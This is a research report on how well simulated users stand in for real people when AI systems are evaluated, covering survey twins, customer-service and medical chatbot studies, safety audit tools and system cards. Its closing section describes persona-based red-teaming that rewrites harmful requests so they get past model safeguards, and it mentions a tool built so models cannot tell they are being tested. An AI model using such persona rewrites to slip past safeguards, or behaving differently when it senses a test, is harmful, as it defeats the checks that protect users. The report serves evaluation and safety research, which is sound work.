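Survey simulations can give good averages and still be poor for small groups. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a method that PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive tested on 57 consumer surveys with 9,300 human respondents. The method reached about 90% of the reliability of a human survey in predicting stated intentions to buy, not purchases. In Morris's simulated political polls, the best overall results were within 4 points of the real ones, but the average error for subgroups was 10 points and could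 reach 30 for the smallest, according to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a stake in the result. The real figures for very small groups are noisy too. With ten evenly divided respondents, the human survey itself would typically be off by about 16 points.

One might hope to fix this with more detail about each person. A digital twin is a simulated respondent modelled on one real individual instead of a demographic profile. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a study from Columbia Business School, used a dataset with about 128,000 characters of information on each of 1,784 people, including personality tests and financial decisions. The researchers gave this to GPT-4.1 and compared the twins' answers with the real people's on 164 new questions:

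| Information given to the model | Accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Everything known about the person | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 |

Almost nine-tenths of the improvement over random answers came without any information about the person. The full record helped more in telling people apart, raising the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones from 0.145 with demographics alone to 0.197. That is still low, corresponding to only about 4% of the variation. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, also concludes that twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they represent.

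The twins were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political and religious views. They also behaved more rationally than the people they were modeled on when questions contained logical traps. A tester checking how a financial assistant handles confused or impulsive customers would therefore get too few of them, even if each twin came from a detailed record of a real customer. The Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) found that its twins were especially unreliable for Republicans and Black adults. Republicans are not a small group, so scarcity can't be the only cause of the unreliability.

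Twins can also do well on familiar questions and badly on new ones. Another Verasight report, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* by Morris, Leff and Enns, tested a system that came within about 2 points of real polls on approval of Donald Trump and voting intentions for Congress, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Neither more data nor bigger models helped.

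Personal information seems to help more in some settings. HugAgent, a study led by researchers at MIT, used interviews with 54 people to predict their views in new situations. According to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), adding the person's own interview raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 39.8% to 63.1%. The best model reached 68.6%, while people asked again two weeks later gave the same answer 85.7% of the time. Longer interviews did not reliably improve the predictions, and slightly worsened them for one model.

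### From survey answers to system failures

A simulation that gets a group's opinions wrong can still measure a system's failure rate correctly. The failure rate for group $g$ depends on how its members behave and how the system handles each kind of behaviour:

$$r_g = \sum_b p(b \mid g)\, f(b)$$

Here $p(b \mid g)$ is the share of the group that behaves in way $b$, and $f(b)$ is the system's failure rate for that behaviour. If the simulation uses the wrong shares $p'(b \mid g)$, the error is

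$$r'_g - r_g = \sum_b \left[p'(b \mid g) - p(b \mid g)\right] f(b)$$

The error is zero if the system fails equally often for every behaviour, no matter how wrong the shares are. For example, misjudging how much conservatives trust banks need not affect a test of whether a bank's chatbot can replace a lost card.

Suppose instead that 20% of a group describe their problems vaguely, and that the chatbot fails for 50% of vague descriptions and 5% of clear ones:

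| Simulated group | Share who are vague | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Matches real people | 20% | 14% |
| Only typical members | 0% | 5% |
| Caricature | 80% | 41% |

The simulation that includes only typical members misses most of the failures. The caricature shows them but makes them look more common than they are, so it may help a developer find problems but would be a poor basis for estimating how many people a problem affects.

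Testing the discharge summaries on simulated patients could lead to both kinds of error. Simulated patients who found nearly every fact would make an unclear document look fine, even though many real readers could not find the same information. With Sonnet 4.5, simulated patients with little education would also have raised complaints about clarity that most real readers in that group did not share. Because the document was being tested, wrong answers led fairly directly to wrong conclusions about it.

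The link is weaker for political and social attitudes. As Chen and colleagues point out, surveys record what people say they think rather than what they do. A model that exaggerates a group's opinions might still imitate its spelling mistakes and incomplete requests well enough to expose a chatbot's weaknesses. Another model could match the group's opinions but write in fluent, orderly prose that its real members would not use.

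## Experiments that replace simulated users with real people

The most direct way to check simulated users is to run the same system on the same tasks with real people. Researchers have done this with customer-service agents, medical chatbots, tutors and writing assistants. Because only the users change, any difference in the results beyond chance must come from them.

### The tasks in τ-bench

Two of these experiments use τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents on 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one task, a simulated customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle. The agent gets tools and a written policy with rules such as when a customer may exchange an order. The simulated customer sees only its instructions and the conversation, and sends a stop signal when it is finished.

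Yao and colleagues wrote every instruction so that only one outcome would be correct. They tested each draft with an agent, read the conversations, and rewrote the instruction until they found no ambiguity. This lets a program score the results, but it also removes some of what makes real customers difficult, since they may not know which order contained the lamp or may change their minds halfway through.

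The program's score often differs from the customer's view. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, real people playing the customers considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that the program scored as successes. The success rates below are the program's scores unless stated otherwise.

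### Dialect, age and country

Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. They removed names and personality traits from the instructions and gave each participant four tasks. In the United States, they recruited white speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) in three age groups. In India, Kenya and Nigeria, they recruited only people aged 18 to 34. Most groups had about 40 people, but the oldest AAVE group had 22. GPT-4o was the agent throughout.

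| Age of US participants | Success with SAE speakers | Success with AAVE speakers | Calibration gap for SAE (points) | Calibration gap for AAVE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35 to 54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

In the other countries, the agent succeeded 46.2% of the time with Indian participants, 43.7% with Nigerians and 43.5% with Kenyans. The calibration gaps were 18.9, 17.6 and 15.6 points.

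With simulated customers, the agent succeeded on 50.0% of the same tasks, which is close to its real success rate with SAE speakers but more than 10 points above its rate with AAVE speakers. If one customer in ten spoke AAVE and the rest spoke SAE, the real overall rate would be 49.5%, so the aggregate score would not reveal the problem.

The difference between the dialect groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for SAE speakers (p < 0.001).

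The cause of the difference is less clear. Both groups' conversations averaged about 15 turns, with 12 or 13 words per customer turn and a polite expression in about a fifth of customer turns. A tester who checked simulated users against these simple measures would have had no reason to treat the groups differently. But the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong model, in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with SAE speakers. The study can't separate the effects of dialect and race, because every AAVE speaker was Black and every SAE speaker was white. People may also type to a shop differently from how they speak every day.

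Simulated customers also exposed different kinds of failure. The agent left out or misstated required information in 31.4% of simulated conversations, compared with 12% to 24% in the human groups. It took unnecessary actions less often with simulated customers than with any human group. Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed conversations of each type and decided who was responsible:

| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customers | Real customers |
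|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

A developer who worked only from simulated failures would therefore spend more time on the agent's own mistakes and less on helping it cope with customers who leave something out or misunderstand.

### How much of the calibration gap is noise

The calibration gaps in the table are partly an artefact of how the experiment measured difficulty. Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with simulated customers, sorted the tasks by number of successes, and then used the same five runs to calculate the simulated success rate. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ chance of failing all five times, which puts it in the 0% level. If real people then succeed on 20% of their attempts, the simulator appears to be off by 20 points even though it was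 right. This is regression to the mean, in which extreme results from a few trials tend to be followed by less extreme ones.

Suppose that the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A task with $k$ successes in five runs then has an expected true rate of $(k+1)/7$:

| Measured in five runs | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true rate | 14% | 29% | 43% | 57% | 71% | 86% |

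Under this assumption, a simulator that behaved exactly like real people would still have a calibration gap of about 8.6 points. The measured gap for SAE speakers was only 11.7. Regression to the mean could account for nearly half of American participants' actual success rate of 30.8% at the 0% level. It explains much less at the 60% level, where they succeeded 39.0% of the time.

Small groups increase the gap further because sampling errors add to it instead of cancelling out. Forty people with four tasks each produce 160 conversations, or about 27 per level. If the true success rate at a level is 50%, the measured rate will be off by nearly 8 percentage points on average. With 22 people, it will be off by about 10.

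Neither problem explains the difference between the dialects, however. Both groups did the same 18 tasks, and the researchers compared both with the same simulated runs, so any task placed in the wrong level was misplaced for both groups. The groups were also similar in size, at around 120 and 100 people, so sampling noise should have inflated their gaps by similar amounts. The 11-point difference in success rates is between the two groups of people, so it doesn't depend on the simulated runs.

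The difference in success also forces the calibration gaps apart, because a sum of absolute differences can't be smaller than the difference between the averages:

$$\sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right| \;\ge\; \left| \sum_i w_i s_i^{\text{human}} - \sum_i w_i s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

With equal weights, the right-hand side is 10.6 points for AAVE speakers and 0.6 for SAE speakers. At least half of the AAVE gap therefore comes from overestimating the agent's success. For SAE speakers, the errors at different levels nearly cancel, as we would expect if much of their gap came from noise and regression to the mean.

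The results for age are weaker. Success fell by 7.6 points from the youngest to the oldest AAVE speakers, with a standard error of at least 6, so the fall may be due to chance. The 19-point difference between dialects among people aged 55 and over is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

The differences between countries were not statistically significant (all p > 0.49). With about 160 conversations per country, a difference would have to be around 11 points to reach significance, so the test could have missed smaller differences.

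All these results come from one agent, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Seshadri and colleagues chose it because it predates τ-bench and so couldn't have seen the tasks in training. A newer agent might ask for missing details more reliably, which could shrink the difference between dialects, but the experiment didn't test this.

### A politeness prompt

Simulated customers were polite in 39.2% of their turns, twice as often as real ones. Seshadri and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling the simulator to use polite expressions at most once or twice per conversation. The calibration gap fell from 20.3 to 15.4 for AAVE speakers but rose from 11.7 to 14.1 for SAE speakers. The added sentence removed most of the difference between the dialects, though partly by making the simulator worse for SAE speakers.

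Politeness was probably not responsible. After the change, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty, but if true success rates are evenly spread, as assumed above, running the original prompt five more times would also move about 11. The total simulated success rate fell only slightly, from 50.0% to 46.7%.

In another trial, the researchers gave simulated customers a name and a city from one of the three other countries. The calibration gap fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and stayed about the same for Nigeria. The simulated customers showed no obvious differences in language, so noise is a plausible explanation for these changes too.

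The choice of simulator model matters about as much as these prompts. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulating the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Thirty-one simulators and the User-Sim Index

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* describes a larger experiment with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. 451 people living in the US played the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. The researchers divided them into three batches, each of which covered every task once, so they could also compare people with other people. Then 31 language models played the same customers.

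The researchers compared behaviour on four dimensions: communication style, how much information the customer gives at a time, how the customer asks for or expresses uncertainty about things, and how the customer reacts to errors. A program counted features of each turn, mostly by matching words and patterns. Some of the differences were large:

| Share of customer turns that | Real people | GPT-4o as customer |
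|---|---|---|
| Have at most three words | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change the request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

For each feature, the similarity between a simulated value $M$ and the human value $H$ is

$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

GPT-4o, for example, scores $2 \times 15.3 / 64.3 \times 100 \approx 48$ for politeness. The User-Sim Index averages six scores: one for each dimension of behaviour, one for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's, and one for the calibration gap. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100. People in one batch scored 92.7 when compared with people in the others.

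Outcomes differed much less than behaviour. The calibration gap was 8.1 points between batches of people, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 8.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lowest of all the simulators. The lowest of 31 results is likely to be partly luck, but four simulators were under 10 points. The regression problem also affects these figures less, because the researchers based each task's difficulty on its average success rate across all the simulators instead of on five runs with one.

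Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 26 out of 100 for communication style and 60.3 on the whole index. A simulator can thus write quite unlike a person and still produce about the right success rate, presumably because the agent handles polite and curt requests equally well. But most of the general-purpose simulators inflated the agent's success rate, which was 63.6% with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

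These averages give little reassurance about rare subgroups, because the researchers reported no results by group and 89% of the participants had English as their main language.

The human data may also lack some unusual people. The researchers kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role properly and answered the survey carefully. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. Some of the rejected participants may have been confused, as some real customers are.

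More capable models aren't necessarily better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, but the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. In a small trial with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, detailed instructions to behave more like a person didn't help either. They made the model less polite, as intended, but also too uncertain. Its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration gap grew from 18 points to 29.

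### What a high realism score can miss

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested measures of realism by deliberately breaking a simulator in ten ways and checking whether existing sets of measures gave the broken versions lower scores. One version approved obviously faulty work, another dropped the user's requirements, and another switched languages after the first message. Three sets of measures detected five or six of the ten defects, while the set the researchers adapted from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none.

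Zhou and colleagues adapted measures from customer service and applied them to tasks such as making web apps and games, so this was a demanding test. They also propose their own set of measures, which detected all ten defects, but they developed it after seeing what the other measures missed. They applied this set to six simulators using 351 real sessions in 23 languages, and no simulator came first on every kind of measure.

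Reading the simulator's replies one at a time is an even weaker check. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use apps, reviewed 312 replies from its simulated user and judged only four to be wrong. This shows that the replies were plausible, but reading them can't reveal which customers the simulation leaves out.

A simulator that lowers an agent's success rate is not necessarily more realistic. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Naous and colleagues trained models on the user's side of real conversations and found that assistants performed substantially worse with these more realistic users. On τ-bench, one such model, UserLM-8B, also lowered the agent's success rate below its level with human users. But UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The researchers attribute the agent's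 lower success rate to UserLM-8B's difficulty following its instructions.

### Patients asking a chatbot for advice

Simulated patients gave a much more misleading result in a medical experiment. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

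The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing every patient. They ran each of the ten scenarios ten times with each chatbot, for a total of 300 conversations.

| | Right course of action | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot given the full scenario | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| Simulated patients with a chatbot | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| Real people with a chatbot | under 44.2% | under 34.5% |

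Simulated patients reproduced over half of the drop seen with real people in naming relevant conditions, but none of the drop in choosing what to do. Real people using a chatbot were also worse than the control group at naming conditions, and no better at choosing what to do.

In 16 of the 30 real conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the person never supplied more. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, but many people didn't include it in their answer. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described a bleed on the brain in similar terms, but only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. The chatbot told that person to get emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

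Simulated patients showed almost none of this variety. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Ten real people would rarely agree so completely. If 80% of people would get a scenario right, ten randomly chosen people would all get it right only about 11% of the time. Running the simulation ten times was therefore much like asking one patient ten times, and it could easily miss a failure that affects one patient in five.

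Bean and colleagues also checked whether simulated accuracy predicted human accuracy from one scenario to the next. A slope of 1 would mean that the two rise together point for point, and 0 would mean no relationship:

| Chatbot | Slope for course of action | Slope for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

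The slopes for course of action are high enough that the simulation would help a tester find the hard scenarios. Nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, so a slope of 0.33 means that people did about 33 points better on scenarios that simulated patients always got right than on those they always got wrong. However, each slope is based on only ten scenarios, so the estimates are very uncertain. The simulation was no help for relevant conditions.

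The experiment is limited as evidence about current systems because the researchers collected the human data between August and October 2024, and all three chatbots are now old. Newer ones may be better at asking patients for missing information. The simulation was also basic. Every simulated patient had the same prompt, which specified no medical knowledge but did not vary education or writing style. A more varied set of simulated patients might have done better.

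Bean and colleagues also did not design the experiment to compare subgroups. The participants roughly matched the UK population, and the scenarios covered common conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and hay fever. The researchers say results might differ for rare conditions or unusual symptoms.

### Where simulation predicted human results

Simulated users have done better at ranking systems than at reproducing what happens to individuals. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, collected 909 conversations in which people used one of nine assistants to solve a maths problem or write a document. They had GPT-4o play the same users, then compared people's ratings of the real conversations with a model's ratings of the simulated ones. When they averaged the ratings for each of 27 combinations of assistant and type of task, the correlation was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for writing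 with a basic prompt, and 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator had a detailed profile of each user. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents, compared with over five dollars for a real one.

The profiles gave the simulator a large advantage, because Dou and colleagues extracted them from the same conversations whose ratings they wanted to predict. A profile could include which mathematical ideas the person struggled with and how long their messages were. A company testing a new product has no such conversations. To use this method for a rare subgroup, the company would first have to record real members of that group using a similar product.

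Averaging also hid how much people's experiences varied. In 12 of 34 pairs of people who had tackled the same maths problem with the same assistant, one person reached the right answer and the other didn't. Even with profiles, the simulators often failed to reproduce grammar mistakes and sentence fragments when writing documents. This is a serious weakness in a test of how an assistant handles people with little schooling.

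In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries compare four chatbots. They used GPT-4o to create a simulated twin of each person from demographic details and the person's own descriptions of their values and what they wanted from AI. Across the whole sample, the twins ranked the chatbots in the same order as the people did, and the estimated strength of preference for each chatbot correlated at 0.98 with the human result. That correlation rests on only four points, but a random order would match the human ranking just one time in 24.

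The twins predicted individual people's preferences only a little better than guessing. They put a pair of chatbots in the same order as the real person about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed about 79% of the time. The twins also picked whichever chatbot came first in 44.9% of trials and whichever came last in 7.2%, while real people had a slight preference for the last. Random ordering cancelled out this bias in the overall ranking, but not for any one person.

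The simulated twins' conversations were much less varied than real people's, and the difference was greatest when Kirk and colleagues asked for a conversation about emotional wellbeing. Real people's conversations varied more on this subject than on any other, while the twins' conversations were similar to one another. The twins also tended to choose safe subjects such as work–life balance, and only real people discussed abortion or the war between Israel and the Palestinians. A test with these twins could rank chatbots correctly for the public as a whole and still include hardly anyone in an unusual emotional state.

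### Customers who lose interest

The human participants in all the experiments above were volunteers following a researcher's instructions. Volunteers pretending to return a lamp are unlikely to give up because the agent annoys them, so role-play may also leave out some of the users whom simulators miss.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. For a sample of these conversations, Chen stopped the conversation at several points and had a model write the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

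The simulated messages were too keen by an average of 0.40 steps for customers who didn't later pay, compared with 0.09 steps for those who did. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, but simulated ones resisted in only 13.5%. Testing a sales agent on these simulated customers would make it look more persuasive than it is.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested. This removed about four-fifths of the average error, but simulated non-buyers were still too keen relative to buyers, and Chen concludes that prompting can't solve the problem. That conclusion is too strong, because the simulator is given only the conversation so far, whereas Chen sorted customers by what they did later. Even a perfect simulator couldn't predict which of two similar customers was about to leave, so it would make the one who left seem too keen and the one who paid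 seem not keen enough. Better evidence of a flaw is that the original simulator was too keen for both groups.

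## Safety evaluations and red-teaming with generated users and scenarios

Researchers can pay volunteers to act out a routine task such as returning a lamp, but they can't ask people in a suicidal crisis to test an unreleased chatbot. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety test for chatbots that talk to people at risk of suicide. The researchers decided against having human actors play the users because it raises ethical questions, costs a lot and can't be automated. Safety testers therefore depend most on generated users in the situations where it is hardest to run a comparison test with real people.

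### How a model writes, plays and grades a test

Petri, the auditing tool described in the first section, explores a model's behaviour broadly. Anthropic's companion tool measures one behaviour at a time. As Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, explain, it works in four stages:

1. A model reads a researcher's description of a behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions, and works out how it might arise.
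2. It writes scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour, specifying the situation, the user and the tested model's instructions.
3. A model plays the user and any tools, and continues until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. A judge model scores the conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues published rates for 16 models and four behaviours, based on three sets of 100 conversations each. These rates measure how often a simulator's attempts to provoke a behaviour succeed, so they don't estimate how often ordinary users would see it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the true prevalence is generally unknown.

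The result also depends on which model does the simulating. When Gupta and colleagues asked for 100 political scenarios, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning ones than any other model. In another experiment, they instructed a model to become steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, then tested it on the same scenarios with several simulators. With GPT-5 as the simulator, the altered model scored only about 1 point higher than the normal one, compared with about 6 points higher with the other simulators. A tester who used only GPT-5 could easily have missed the behaviour.

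Bloom distinguished nine of ten deliberately altered models from their normal versions when Claude Opus 4.1 ran the conversations. In the tenth case, the normal model showed the behaviour just as often. This is good evidence that Bloom detects general tendencies. But the researchers had instructed the altered models to show each trait generally, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether Bloom would detect failures that affect only one small group of users.

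Petri's coverage depends on its seeds, the short instructions from which the auditor builds each scenario. *Petri*, the post that introduced the tool, describes tests of 14 models with 111 seeds, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now offers over 170. Anthropic's audits are larger. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the company's method, each model goes through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, and a judge scores it on roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. As with Synthea's disease modules, a particular kind of user is likely to appear only if someone writes a scenario that calls for it.

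The latest version of Petri has an add-on called Dish, which Anthropic designed to make tests harder for a model to recognise. Dish runs each test with the instructions and supporting software the model would have in real use. This makes the setting more realistic but doesn't change who the simulated users are.

### Simulated people at risk of suicide

VERA-MH has 100 personas, which vary in age, gender, financial stress, social isolation, access to care and history of suicidal thoughts. Clinicians set the mix at 30 personas with high suicide risk, 30 with medium risk, 30 with low risk and 10 with none. At the recommended two conversations per persona, a chatbot has 60 conversations with high-risk personas. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Over 1 Million People a Week Discuss Suicide With ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal thinking. At that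 rate, a random sample would need about 40,000 users to include 60 such people.

Oversampling solves the problem for high-risk users as a whole, but not for small groups among them. Belli and colleagues assigned the other traits at random and independently. If three traits each describe a fifth of the personas, an average of only 0.8 personas would have all three, and about 45% of the time none would. Traits that tend to occur together in real people, as isolation and lack of care may, would also appear together too rarely. Clinicians checked the final list for accuracy and representativeness, which may have corrected the most obvious problems.

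The personas have no race, and their names are hidden from the simulator, because Belli and colleagues feared the simulator would produce stereotypes. The choice is reasonable given the caricatures in the survey experiments, but it means the test can't show whether a chatbot treats racial groups differently. VERA-MH also runs only in English and mainly reflects American culture.

The published results cover five aspects of the chatbot's replies, such as whether it notices the risk and whether it guides the user to human help. For each aspect, they show the share of relevant conversations in which the chatbot followed best practice, fell short with little potential for harm, or could have caused serious harm. They don't compare groups of users, such as older and younger ones. A tester could make that comparison because the software is open source, but each group would have few conversations.

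Early versions of the simulated users wrote long, grammatical messages and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues changed the instructions to make the users terser and let them leave when the conversation stopped helping. Many then left, apparently frustrated. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who read simulated conversations found the users mostly realistic overall and somewhat realistic in how they communicated. The users' level of suicide risk usually matched the instructions. Their openness about that risk matched exactly in only a minority of conversations, although most mismatches were off by one category.

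This weakness matters because AI tools can perform poorly when signs of suicidal thinking are ambiguous or implicit. If a simulated user who should hide such thoughts mentions them openly, the chatbot has an easier task than it would with a real person who hides them. In the study, disclosure often differed from the instructions, but a consistent bias towards openness would be more damaging than errors in both directions.

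Judging is a smaller concern because the judge models agreed with clinicians at least as well as clinicians agreed with one another (0.77, corrected for chance). A full evaluation, in which Claude and GPT models play the users and judge the replies, costs about $220. Two of the four chatbots that Belli and colleagues tested come from those families, so the shared blind spots discussed in the theory section could affect the results.

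### Groups in system cards

AI companies publish many of their safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has separate sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and political bias, which are mostly topics of conversation rather than kinds of user.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate results for one group, users under 18. The tests cover sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. They use difficult examples derived from real conversations, and GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories. OpenAI warns that the scores don't show how often such failures occur in typical use.

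| Test | Users or situations covered | Main breakdown of results |
|---|---|---|
| Petri | Simulated users and tools in scenarios built from seeds | Behaviour, such as deception |
| Bloom | Scenarios generated for one chosen behaviour | Behaviour |
| VERA-MH | 100 personas, 90 of them at some risk of suicide | Aspect of the chatbot's response |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 safeguard tests | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias | Topic |
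| GPT-6 Astra under-18 tests | Difficult cases derived from real conversations | Topic, for under-18s only |

Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The score fell in the range that the company associates with a higher level of risk, but the company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to reveal differences between strong models and because the campaign's targets were simulated. The same caution would apply to a reassuring result from simulated users.

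### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

Red-teamers want to know whether a failure exists, and a highly unrepresentative population can be ideal for finding one. To claim that a system is safe to deploy, evaluators also need to know how often it fails, so it matters how large each group is and how closely its simulated members behave like real ones.

Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of users and the system fails in 20% of its conversations. In a representative sample, each conversation has a 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 chance of revealing the failure. If $w$ is the group's share, $r$ its failure rate and $n$ the number of independent conversations, the probability of missing the failure is

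$$P(\text{miss}) = (1 - wr)^n$$

If every simulated user belongs to the group, $w$ is 1 and far fewer conversations are enough:

| Test | Chance of missing the failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 representative conversations | 82% |
| 15,000 representative conversations | 5% |
| 14 conversations with faithful members of the group | 4% |
| 14 conversations with members who trigger it only 2% of the time | 75% |

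Even 2,300 representative conversations, the number of sessions in Anthropic's audit, would miss this failure 63% of the time. Targeting the group cuts the number of conversations needed about a thousandfold, but only if the simulation is faithful. If the simulated members trigger the failure 2% of the time, a tester would need 149 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it, and could not tell from the test itself that 14 were too few.

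The calculation also assumes that the 14 conversations are independent. If the simulator produced essentially the same person every time, the chance of missing the failure could be as high as 80%, the same as with a single conversation. This is a realistic concern because the simulated patients in the medical experiment nearly always succeeded or failed together. Bloom has a diversity setting that controls how much the scenarios vary. At 0.2, it writes ten distinct scenarios for a set of 50 conversations and makes four variations of each, so the set may provide much less evidence than 50 independent conversations would.

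Judges can also miss failures. If the judge detects only half of them, the observed failure rate falls from 20% to 10%, and the tester needs 29 faithful conversations instead of 14.

Showing that a failure is rare takes far more conversations than finding a common one. If a system passes $m$ independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

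$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/m}$$

After 14 conversations without a failure, the group's failure rate could still be as high as 19%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 such conversations, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 2,995. A generator can produce that many in an afternoon, but the bound applies to simulated members of the group. It also holds for real members only if they trigger the failure no more often than simulated members do.

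To estimate how much a group adds to the overall failure rate, a tester also has to know the group's real share of users. OpenAI can estimate that share for people who show explicit signs of suicidal thinking because it can analyse its own traffic. An outside tester usually can't, and nobody can estimate it for a group that hasn't been identified.

### Persona-based red-teaming

Automated red-teaming tools often start with a list of harmful requests and have a language model rewrite them in different ways. RainbowPlus, for example, varies the type of harm and the style of attack. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) added a persona to each rewrite, so that the model also varies who seems to be asking. The personas included experts in attacking AI systems, such as a political strategist, and ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor or a stay-at-home mother.

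In one version, a model invents a new persona for each request and scores its suitability from 0 to 1. The program switches to the new persona if it scores at least as well as the current one. Deng and colleagues found that breaking ties in favour of new personas stopped the program from settling on a single high-scoring persona.

Deng and colleagues started from up to 150 harmful requests and tested six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. Adding personas made more attacks succeed than using RainbowPlus alone and kept the requests about as diverse, although the improvement varied with the persona and how the program used it. They measured diversity partly by converting requests into numerical representations of their meaning and calculating the distances between them. These distances can't show whether requests written as a yoga instructor resemble those of real yoga instructors,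 because they only measure how much the generated requests differ from one another.

The experiment also measures a different kind of failure from most of those in this report. It tests whether a persona helps a harmful request get past a model's safeguards, not whether the model fails real people who fit that persona. An attack using the persona of an elderly user with little schooling might succeed without showing whether the model gives such users bad medical advice. Selecting personas that suit an attack is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but the resulting success rate can't be used to estimate how often failures occur.

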